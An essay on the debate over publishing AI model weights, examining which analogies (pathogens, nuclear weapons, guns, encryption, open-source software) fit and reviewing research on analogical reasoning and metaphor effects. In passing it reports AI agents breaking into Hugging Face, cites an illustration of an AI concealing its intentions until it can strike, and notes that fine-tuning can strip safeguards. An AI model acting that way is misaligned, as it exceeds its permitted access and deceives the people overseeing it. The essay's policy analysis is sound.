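# Analogies in the debate over releasing powerful AI models: pathogens, nuclear weapons, firearms, encryption and open-source software

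## What is decided when a model's weights are released, and why do people reach for comparisons?

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine how the model responds to a request. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. After training a model, its developer must therefore decide who gets a copy. It can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model, or it can publish them for anyone to download.

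Governments also take an interest in that choice. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). People who argue over such measures usually compare publishing a model to publishing a virus's genome, spreading nuclear weapons, selling guns, exporting encryption or sharing source code. They generally choose a comparison with a policy in mind.

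### A service and a download

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's website, app or API, which is a channel for sending requests from one program to another. Every request passes through the developer's computers. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for example, uses automated systems to screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can shut down an account, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

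Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The user needs no account, and the developer cannot see how the model is used. Running a model can be harder than downloading it, however. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open models fit on a personal device. Others need specialised hardware that few people own, although users can also run models on rented cloud computers.

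Access to a model can range from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels. The table below follows its scheme, and the last example comes from Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by a researcher who builds such models.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
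|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Build the model's answers into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding the weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
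| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study how the developer trained it, under licence terms | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

People often loosely call everything in the bottom three rows "open source". Lambert reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate the work. Such releases are rare among leading models. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. However, a Swiss public consortium did publish the weights, data and training code for a national model.

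Many releases also carry a licence. Some licences allow nearly any use, while others forbid certain uses or require large businesses to sign a separate agreement, and much of this remains untested in court. In any case, a licence does little to prevent forbidden uses. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites this episode to argue that what people can technically do with the weights matters more than what the licence permits.

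A developer can also move down the table over time. In a staged release, it starts with a small group, perhaps vetted outside auditors, and widens access as confidence grows. The stages can be short. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched its Kimi K3 model as a service on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Within three days of the launch, demand had exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and publishing the weights would let other companies host the model on their own computers, so safety was not the obvious reason for releasing it in this order.

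### What nobody can take back

Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a listing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy stored or reposted elsewhere. Released models are also harder to repair, because a company can fix a closed model for every user at once, while people who downloaded a model get the fix only if they choose to install the new version.

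Holders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model takes to develop. It is a large part of why people want weights, because it lets them adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. When changing the model, a holder can also deliberately remove its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that should make it refuse harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues note that a well-meaning holder can weaken them by accident.

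*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes open release as one-directional: a developer can open a closed model later, but it cannot close an open one. The developer therefore can't try out a release and withdraw it if things go badly. By publishing, it in effect accepts every modification that anyone will ever make to the model, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Waiting isn't always better, because it means losing the benefits of release in the meantime, and a rival may publish an equally strong model anyway.

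A closed model's weights could also get out if thieves copied the file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but its contributors doubt that AI data centres could hold off the best-resourced attackers.

### What people hope for and what they fear

People who favour releasing weights usually argue first that it helps research. Some work on how models function internally, and on how to make them behave as intended, requires direct access to the weights, which an API does not provide. Outsiders with a copy can also check a developer's claims about its model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists safety research and decentralising power as benefits of open weights, in a passage mostly about their risks.

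Competition is also at stake. Three providers handle about 88 per cent of the AI requests that American enterprises send through APIs in live products, according to Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* says that some firms that depend on closed models have reportedly run up bills of hundreds of millions of dollars and have begun to ration use.

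Others care more about who controls the tool. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be a user's property, and might make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, gives an example in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He describes a dissident planning a protest overnight, who cannot risk sending her plans to a company that may have to hand them to a government. Countries have a similar worry, because one that rents its AI from abroad can lose access to it. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, which has made this an issue of national rivalry as well as independence.

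Cyberattack is the most immediate fear about releasing a model's weights. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk because anyone could download and modify it. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in July that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability. But defenders want open models too. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face that same month, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions set off closed models' security filters.

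People dread biological weapons more, fearing that a model could coach somebody who has the motive but lacks the expertise. A loss of oversight underlies both concerns. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model cannot watch for abuse, trace an incident to its source, or make sure that AI-generated text and images carry a label. They leave out the fear that an AI system might escape human control because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release increases that risk.

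Hardware limits both the benefits and the dangers of releasing weights. Gladstein concedes that the models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much computing power and skill that, for now, the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Anything that removes this obstacle for a lone dissident would also remove it for a lone terrorist.

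Some participants in the debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, publishes the GLM models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow, and much of it seems to support his complaint.

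### Thin evidence and familiar cases

Most of the feared harm has not happened. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI help as a credible concern. With no such attack to investigate, the paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. Özcan and colleagues warn against reading the absence of catastrophe as evidence of safety. That seems right, if only because last year's models are a poor guide to what people will do with much stronger ones.

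Release also eliminates some of the evidence that would settle the matter, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model cannot count the abuses or the good uses. Özcan and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for the economic value of open-weight models. They found few studies, so they used open-source software as an analogy, relying on an estimate that it will add about 2.2 per cent to national economies in the long run. Direct studies of harm have produced conflicting results. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) attribute the conflict partly to different assumptions about what counts as risk.

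Someone who has to decide anyway will look for a past case whose outcome is known. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) observes that people use comparisons to understand a new technology, explain it to others, guess what may happen and design rules. Lawyers also use comparisons because extending an existing law to cover something new is easier than writing another, and it avoids reopening old disputes about the law's purpose.

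Five comparisons recur in the argument over weights:

- If publishing weights is like publishing a dangerous pathogen's genome, then somebody should review the information before it appears and control who may work with it.
- If it is like spreading nuclear weapons, then governments should agree on non-proliferation, with international inspection and control of scarce inputs such as advanced chips.
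- If it is like letting everyone own a gun, then the policy is either licensing and background checks or a right to bear AI, depending on who is making the comparison.
- If it is like exporting encryption, which the United States once restricted as military technology, then controls will fail and governments should not bother with them.
- If it is like sharing open-source software, then publication should stay free, so that many people can build on the work and find its flaws.

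In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) ties the choice of governance model to the features of the technology. Nuclear-style governance may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes great resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, Vermeer looks to the rules for genetic engineering and advises caution about copying those for encryption. An open-weight model is hard to place in this scheme because training it requires great resources and chips that can be monitored, but copying it afterwards requires neither. Publishing a model's weights can therefore move it from the first category towards the second.

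Few writers use only one comparison. The blogger Tom Bedor, in *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (2026), uses open-source software to explain why companies would sensibly give a model away, and the history of encryption to explain why a government could not stop them. Scott Alexander's essay opens by likening open weights to open-source software. It then reports the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", which supporters have adapted from the gun debate, discusses the poor record of real bioterrorists, and uses Pearl Harbor to illustrate the separate danger of an AI that conceals its intentions until it can strike. Alexander declares himself neutral, so advocates are not the only ones who combine comparisons.

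Opponents of release mix their comparisons just as freely. An essay in Open Forum, *Balance of terror*, asks readers to imagine handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth, then warns of bioweapons, and takes its title from the Cold War phrase for nuclear deterrence. Supporters of release also use the gun comparison. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a newsletter of July 2026, calls AI the frontier of the Second Amendment, the American constitutional right to bear arms. The summary of Lopez Conte (2026), *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the phrase "open-source AI proliferation", which combines a term from programming with one from arms control. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies backed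 in July, opens with the software pioneers of the 1980s.

These five comparisons are a small share of those made for AI. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 LawAI review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 and sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what it does to the world. They include brains, aliens, slaves, electricity, toxins and a blurry photograph of the web. Maas also notes what each one draws to a policymaker's attention. Treating AI as software raises bugs and open development; treating it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons raises races between states and proliferation; treating it as a product raises procurement and product safety. Of the five, only nuclear weapons and software appear by name. Pathogens, firearms and encryption come to mind only when the question narrows from what AI is to what happens when copies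 of something spread beyond anyone's control.

In a brief discussion of release, Maas notes that some people resist limits on publication by presenting AI as an open science, in which researchers share their findings whatever the risk, while others borrow from computer security, where disclosure helps defenders. Maas suspects that both analogies may misjudge whether attackers or defenders gain. Maas also holds that an analogy cannot in some sense be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is too lenient for this debate, because anyone who likens weights to uranium or source code relies on claims about how easily weights can be copied, who can use them and whether anyone can get them back, and those claims can be false.

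## What makes an argument from analogy good or bad?

The claims inside a comparison are easier to check once somebody writes the argument out in full. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the new case the target. The argument then runs:

1. The source has features F1, F2, … Fn, and it had outcome Q.
2. The target also has features F1, F2, … Fn.
3. So the target will probably have outcome Q, or something like it.

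Suppose the source is encryption, the target is model weights, and the shared feature is that anyone can copy either one for free. If export controls on encryption failed, the argument's conclusion is that controls on weights will fail too.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out that nobody has found an acceptable set of rules for valid inference by analogy, or even a plausible candidate. Philosophers have had more success with looser criteria for judging individual arguments, though the most obvious criterion is a poor one.

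### Why counting similarities fails

An analogy seems to get stronger with each similarity and weaker with each difference. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill expressed this as a probability. If two things share nine of their ten known properties, and we know a good deal about both, he reasoned, there is a 0.9 probability that the second will have any further property of the first.

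But there is no fixed way to count similarities. Someone comparing model weights with software might list that both are digital, fit on a disk, can be sent over the internet and can be copied for free. Those could be four similarities or one described four times. The person making the list also usually has a side. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an advocate will play up the similarities and a critic the differences, so neither list is a fair sample.

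Some similarities are also worthless as evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same holds for lines of equal length. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too. Mill excluded resemblances that we know to be irrelevant, but most of the work in judging an analogy is deciding which ones those are.

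The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to do that work in her 1966 book *Models and Analogies in Science*. Her simplest example, which Paul Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces, is a table for someone wondering whether there are people on the Moon:

| Earth | Moon |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| humans | ? |

Hesse called the similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations, and the relations within a column, usually causes and effects, vertical relations. Humans need an atmosphere to breathe, but the Earth's roundness has little to do with their being here. The Moon's roundness is therefore no reason to expect people on it, while its lack of air is a strong reason not to. Counting one similarity and one difference would not show that the difference matters more.

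Hesse set three requirements for a good analogy: observable similarities between the two cases, a causal link between the shared features and the outcome, and no known essential difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds these requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its passage through metals. Pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity, so Franklin guessed that it would also attract lightning. This was a good guess even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to the thirteenth. Which differences are essential also depends on the question. The Moon's lack of an atmosphere matters when asking whether people live there, but not when asking whether it casts a shadow.

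A political analogy can also fail by assuming the conclusion it is meant to support. Nappo (2021) quotes Hesse on the old argument that citizens should obey the state as a son obeys his father. The state resembles a father only if we already accept that it protects its citizens and deserves obedience in return, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Anyone who calls the release of a model "proliferation" similarly assumes that the model is a weapon.

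### Relations matter more than appearances

Like Hesse, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) rejected counting similarities, but she asked how people understand analogies rather than which ones deserve belief. *Structure-Mapping* proposes that people carry over the relations between objects and discard the objects' individual attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because each stores energy and releases it to power something else. The comparison doesn't depend on their size, colour or substance, or on the cylindrical shape they tend to share.

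Analogies don't carry over every relation. In the comparison between an atom and the solar system, the sun is both heavier and hotter than its planets, but only "heavier" carries over to the nucleus and its electrons. Gentner explains that mass is connected to the other relations in the analogy, while temperature is not. The gravitational force between the sun and a planet is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The electric force between a nucleus and an electron has the same form, with charges in place of masses. In both systems the lighter body responds more to the force, so it orbits the heavier one. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit are therefore connected, and changing one affects the rest. Gentner calls the preference for such connected sets of relations systematicity.

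By this standard, it might matter that the owner of a gun or a model can use it without asking the maker, particularly if that fact connects to others, such as the maker's inability to stop a dangerous user later. It doesn't matter that a gun is made of metal and a model consists of numbers.

Systematicity is a better guide than a count of similarities, but it can still mislead. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But ancient Mars was probably a better place for life, because cold hinders it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that a closer match can make an argument weaker. We have to know whether a shared feature helped cause the outcome or hindered it.

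### Bartha's test

*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha 2020) sets out Bartha's own test. The person making the argument must first state clearly what connected the source's features to the outcome. Only the features on which that connection depends are critical, and the rest don't matter. The person must then ask whether the same connection could hold in the target. At least one critical feature must be known to be present in the target, and none may be known to be absent.

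Bartha applies the test to mathematics and science, but it also suits court cases. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held that a ginger beer manufacturer owed a duty of reasonable care to a woman who fell ill after drinking from a bottle with a dead snail in it. Later courts considered whether the same principle covered a lift that collapsed after an engineering firm repaired it badly, and a defective crane that injured a workman.

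The first step is to state the link, which here is a legal reason rather than a physical cause. The manufacturer owed a duty because carelessness could foreseeably hurt the consumer and the consumer could not examine the product before using it. Those are the critical features, and it doesn't matter to the argument that the product was a drink, that it came in a bottle or that the contaminant was a snail.

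In the lift case, careless repairs could foreseeably injure a passenger, who could not inspect the machinery. Both critical features are present, so the analogy holds, and the court extended the principle to the engineering firm. In the crane case, injury was just as foreseeable, but the workman had the opportunity to examine the crane and even knew about its defects. The analogy fails because one critical feature is absent, and the court reached the same conclusion.

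Counting similarities would have grouped a lift with a crane rather than with a bottle of ginger beer, because the two machines have far more in common.

If an argument passes the test, Bartha claims only that its conclusion is plausible enough to investigate, since some critical features may still be unknown in the target. The test also depends on identifying the link correctly. Two historians who agree that a policy failed may disagree about why, and they will then list different critical features. They can at least use the test to see what they disagree about.

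The philosopher John Norton doubts that any such general scheme is worth having. He argues that each good analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both cases. When Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, he concluded that they were mountain tops. He could infer this because sunlight casts shadows the same way on the Moon as on the Earth. Once that fact is established, the Earth is merely a convenient example. Bartha answers that people often reason well by analogy before they have found the fact that unites the two cases, and that they look for it because of the analogy.

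An advocate who compares AI to another technology may be able to state the general claim behind the comparison, for instance that governments never manage to contain information that anyone can copy for free. We can then test that claim against every case it covers, not just the advocate's favourite. If the advocate cannot state a general claim, the comparison is a hypothesis.

### What the comparison is for

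An analogy needs to be better for prediction than for any other use. Engineers can predict the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water flowing through a model, because the same equations describe both the stresses and the flow. Nobody has equations like that for the spread of AI models, so predictions by analogy in this debate deserve much less confidence.

An analogy can be much weaker if it is only meant to suggest a hypothesis. Charles Darwin wrote that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but he thought this was enough to justify checking whether natural selection explained the facts. Franklin wrote "Let the experiment be made" at the end of his list of the properties of lightning.

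An analogy can justify a policy only if the policy worked in the source case, the reasons it worked also apply in the new case, and the people affected there are willing to accept its drawbacks. A legal argument from analogy can instead appeal to consistency, because courts follow precedent partly so that people can foresee how judges will treat them. A lawyer might therefore argue that model weights should be treated like source code without predicting that the two will have the same effects.

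An analogy used as a warning only has to show a real possibility, so it can hold despite a difference that would ruin a prediction. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) discusses people who cite the Munich Agreement of 1938 to argue against giving Ukrainian territory to Russia. That agreement let Nazi Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in return for promises of peace. Russia has nuclear weapons and Germany did not, so Russia may well behave differently. This difference undermines a confident forecast of a wider war, but not the warning that an aggressor's promises may be worthless.

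Warnings by analogy are easy to produce, because almost any new technology resembles some past disaster in some way. It seems sensible to ask what would be lost by heeding one. A far-fetched warning may justify a few weeks of testing before a release, but a permanent ban would require a much better argument.

Some analogies are easy to miss because they supply only vocabulary and nobody presents them as arguments. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI describes how the US military came to treat the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. That framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

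An analogy that predicts badly may also suggest a useful measure, such as licensing or inspection, that nobody had considered. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who studied how officials use history, thought that several analogies usually served better than a single familiar one. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they wanted decision-makers to begin by listing what they knew and what was unclear, so that an early comparison would not determine the answer. The Strategist recommends asking what new evidence would make the analogy implausible. Someone who cannot think of any is probably using the analogy to defend a conclusion they have already reached.

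### Seven features to check

People who liken weights to pathogens, nuclear weapons, guns, encryption or software rely on different facts, but most of those facts concern seven features.

| Feature | What to ask about the source and about weights |
|---|---|
| Cost of copying | What does one more usable copy cost? |
| Possibility of recall | Can anyone withdraw or disable copies that others already hold? |
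| Material chokepoint | Does making or using it require something scarce that a government can control? |
| Cost of independent re-creation | What would it take to produce an equivalent without having a copy? |
| Breadth of use | How many legitimate purposes does it serve, and how easily can anyone separate them from harmful ones? |
| Offence–defence balance | Does spreading it help attackers or defenders more? |
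| Marginal risk | How much harm does release add to what people could already do? |

Judging an analogy by the number of matching features would repeat Mill's mistake. A comparison can match on six of the seven features and still fail because the outcome in the source case depended on the seventh. Copying, recall, chokepoints and re-creation mainly affect whether anyone can keep a capability from spreading, while breadth of use, the offence–defence balance and marginal risk affect whether preventing its spread would be worth the effort.

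The cost of copying determines whether a limited release stays limited. If each copy is expensive to make, a government can control how many exist by controlling the manufacturers. If copies are free, a single recipient can supply everyone else, so vetting the first thousand people to receive a model's weights achieves little once one of them posts the file.

How much of the caution has to come before a release depends on whether the thing released can be recalled. Nobody can take back model weights, so all the caution has to come before they are released. Something that is cheap to copy can sometimes still be recalled. A streaming service can send a film to another viewer for almost nothing and still remove it from every viewer's screen, but a publisher can't recall printed books, even though each one costs money to make.

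A government that cannot control information can still restrict its use if that use depends on a material chokepoint, such as scarce equipment. Dangerous instructions may be less alarming if following them takes a rare material or a specialised laboratory. For AI, the chokepoint usually proposed is advanced chips, though controlling the chips used to train a model may do little to restrict people who later run it on fewer or weaker ones.

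Keeping a model's weights private achieves less when others can easily re-create the model, because it delays the spread of a capability only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. Judging by the British estimate for cyber capability, that delay may last only a few months, which is useful mainly if defenders spend the time repairing their systems.

The range of uses a technology has determines who is burdened by restricting it. Banning something with one harmful purpose deprives the public of almost nothing. A general-purpose model helps with medicine, teaching and programming as well as with crime, and a developer cannot publish only the harmless part of it. Restrictions on widely useful tools are also harder to enforce, since it is hard to infer what people intend from the fact that they have one.

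The offence–defence balance determines whether more users mean more harm or less. Maas doubts the comparison with computer security because AI may exploit weaknesses in society that are much more expensive to patch than software, if they can be patched at all. One example is people's readiness to trust a familiar voice on the telephone. The balance can also differ between fields, so the same release might help defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology.

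Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what already exists. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 attempts at some crime succeed with existing tools, and that 3 in 1,000 would succeed with the help of a newly released model. If the number of attempts stays the same, the release adds one success per 1,000 attempts, not three. If more people attempt the crime because of the model, the added harm is greater. The other features also affect this figure. For instance, a single release adds less risk when rivals can easily build an equivalent. Comparing each new model only with those already published can hide the cumulative risk, because ten releases in a row may each add very little but together add a great deal.

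## Do analogies change what people and governments decide?

A bad comparison does harm only if somebody acts on it. A legislator who likens model weights to enriched uranium and votes to restrict them may have been persuaded by the comparison, or may have already wanted restrictions and chosen the comparison to persuade others. In the second case, refuting the comparison would not change the legislator's vote.

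Psychologists can tell these possibilities apart by randomly assigning people different comparisons and asking them all the same question. But their subjects are mostly students and paid volunteers, whose answers have no consequences. Historians study decisions that had major consequences, but they cannot see what would have happened without the analogy.

### Reminders of past wars

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students a made-up crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. Some students read a version with reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam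 War. These details had no bearing on what to do, but students who read the Second World War version leaned more towards intervention.

In two similar studies that Gilovich ran on American football, irrelevant comparisons influenced even experienced people. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the description compared them with a professional in the same position. These small samples show that a superficial resemblance can influence a judgement, but they are a poor guide to how much it usually does.

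Superficial resemblance probably matters most when people are recalling a past case. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, review evidence that people recall cases largely by surface similarity but pay more attention to causes and roles once they have a case in front of them. In a public debate, an advocate usually supplies the case, so the audience doesn't have to recall one.

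Spellman and Holyoak studied how people use a comparison they have been given. In January 1991, in the two days after the Gulf War began, they asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, was like Hitler, and then to find Second World War counterparts for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George Bush. Of the 122 who tried, 42 knew enough history to give usable answers. Twenty-one of them matched Bush to Franklin Roosevelt and the United States to the wartime United States, and 13 matched Bush to Churchill and the United States to Britain. Only eight did not match Bush and the United States to a leader and his own country.

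One match also affected the next. Among students who had matched the United States to itself and found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain as that counterpart, while none of those who had matched the United States to Britain did.

In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war. All four were accurate, but they emphasised different people and countries. After a version that stressed Roosevelt and American supplies, 11 students chose Roosevelt and the United States, and one chose Churchill and Britain. After a version that stressed Churchill and the British war effort, two chose Roosevelt and the United States, and 11 chose Churchill and Britain. An advocate can therefore change how people understand an analogy without telling them anything false. Someone who accepts that model weights are like uranium will presumably look for counterparts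 to the mine, the smuggler and the inspector. What they find will depend on which history of nuclear weapons they have read.

Spellman and Holyoak come close to claiming that an analogy led the United States into the Gulf War, but their experiments cannot support that. The researchers asked students who corresponded to whom, regardless of whether they thought the comparison was apt, and did not measure whether it made anyone more willing to fight.

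### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on comparisons and policy concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, but everyone saw the same crime figures. The researchers then asked what the city should do and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty.

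The researchers had first asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or a literal virus loose in a city. They wanted to catch and cage the beast, and to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. If readers carry these ideas over to crime, describing crime as a beast should produce more support for enforcement. The table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement or who, when asked what they would investigate, chose the police or prisons.

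| What people read or did | People in the sample | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor repeated through the paragraph | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Metaphor in one word of the first sentence | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", then read a paragraph without either | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| One-word metaphor first, then chose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One-word metaphor last, then chose what to investigate | 190 recruited | 31% | 36% |

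Merely thinking about a beast or a virus made no difference, so the effect seems to depend on applying the word to crime. The effect also disappeared when the metaphor came at the end, although it was then fresh in people's minds. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that readers use an early metaphor to interpret what follows. The paragraph about crime later mentioned the city's "vulnerabilities" and weakened "defense systems", whose meaning depends on whether readers are picturing a beast or a virus. On this account, "proliferation" in the title of a paper about open models would influence readers more than a comparison to nuclear weapons in the last paragraph.

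In the first experiment, only 3 per cent of people picked out the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. In a follow-up paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

The most striking claim in the 2011 paper is that one word made more difference than a person's political party. The gap in the one-word experiment grew from 17 to 22 percentage points once the researchers allowed for people who wanted more police to prevent crime rather than punish it. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 8 or 9 points. If the claim is right, anyone who coins a popular comparison for AI has a great deal of power.

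### The dispute over the crime experiments

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted this and ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a version that called crime a "problem", because comparing only the beast and virus versions cannot show which metaphor changes minds. They also tested a text without the other suggestive phrases, and in two of the experiments they asked people for their preferences both before and after reading.

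They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The largest had 1,026 participants. Scores ranged from 0 for people who chose two reform measures to 2 for those who chose two enforcement measures. The average was 1.05 when the text called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called crime a virus and 1.10 when it called crime a problem. Simply reading about crime did make a difference. In the Dutch experiment, it raised the average from 1.16 to 1.44, whichever version people read.

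In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that Steen and colleagues had relied on an outdated classification of one of the five measures, a neighbourhood watch programme with community outreach. In 2011 people had rated the programme 59 on a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, but in 2014 a new group rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and combined part of the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new experiment of their own. In the combined data, 34.0 per cent of people who had read "beast" chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 per cent of those who had read "virus".

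This defence of the finding isn't very reassuring. Under the old classification, the same combined data show an effect in the wrong direction, with the virus metaphor making people slightly more supportive of enforcement. The neighbourhood watch was also the only one of the five measures whose popularity clearly varied with the metaphor. The result therefore depends on how that one measure is classified, and its earlier rating came from just 35 people.

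A further experiment in the 2015 paper is more convincing because it left out the neighbourhood watch. It asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. Among those who had read "beast", 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who had read "virus". Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points on the same question, nearly three times as much. The researchers' own data therefore contradict their claim that a metaphor matters more than party.

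An effect this small is also easy to miss. Thibodeau and Boroditsky put it at 0.09 on Cohen's *w*, a measure on which 0.1 counts as small. Detecting an effect of that size four times out of five takes about 970 people (roughly 7.84 divided by the square of *w*). With 521 people, the chance of detecting it is only slightly better than 50%. About 700 people read the beast or virus versions in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, so their failure to find an effect doesn't rule out one of this size. A one-word metaphor most likely changes the choices of between zero and eight people in a hundred.

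Arguments about model weights, however, rarely rely on a single word. A 2019 meta-analysis of experiments on political metaphors, by Britta Brugman, Christian Burgers and Barbara Vis, separates those that varied individual words, such as "beast" and "virus", from those that varied the broader logic of a message. Someone who explains at length why weights are like uranium, and what governments did about uranium, is making a whole argument. That may persuade more people than a single word would, but some of them will be responding to the facts in it rather than to the comparison.

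### Korea and the decision to fight in Vietnam

In the well-known book *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong argues that analogies influenced the decisions of President Lyndon Johnson's government to bomb North Vietnam and send American ground troops to South Vietnam in 1965. Officials kept referring to three earlier events: the Munich Agreement; the Korean War, in which American-led forces saved South Korea from a communist invasion; and Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 defeat that led France to withdraw from Vietnam.

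According to Khong, an analogy helps officials answer six questions: what kind of situation they face, what is at stake, what they should do, whether it will work, whether it is right, and what could go wrong. Officials who had Korea in mind saw North Vietnam as an invader, the containment of communism as the stakes, and intervention as the remedy. Korea also gave them reason to think that intervention could succeed and was morally justified, but that it might bring China into the war, as it had in 1950 when American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border.

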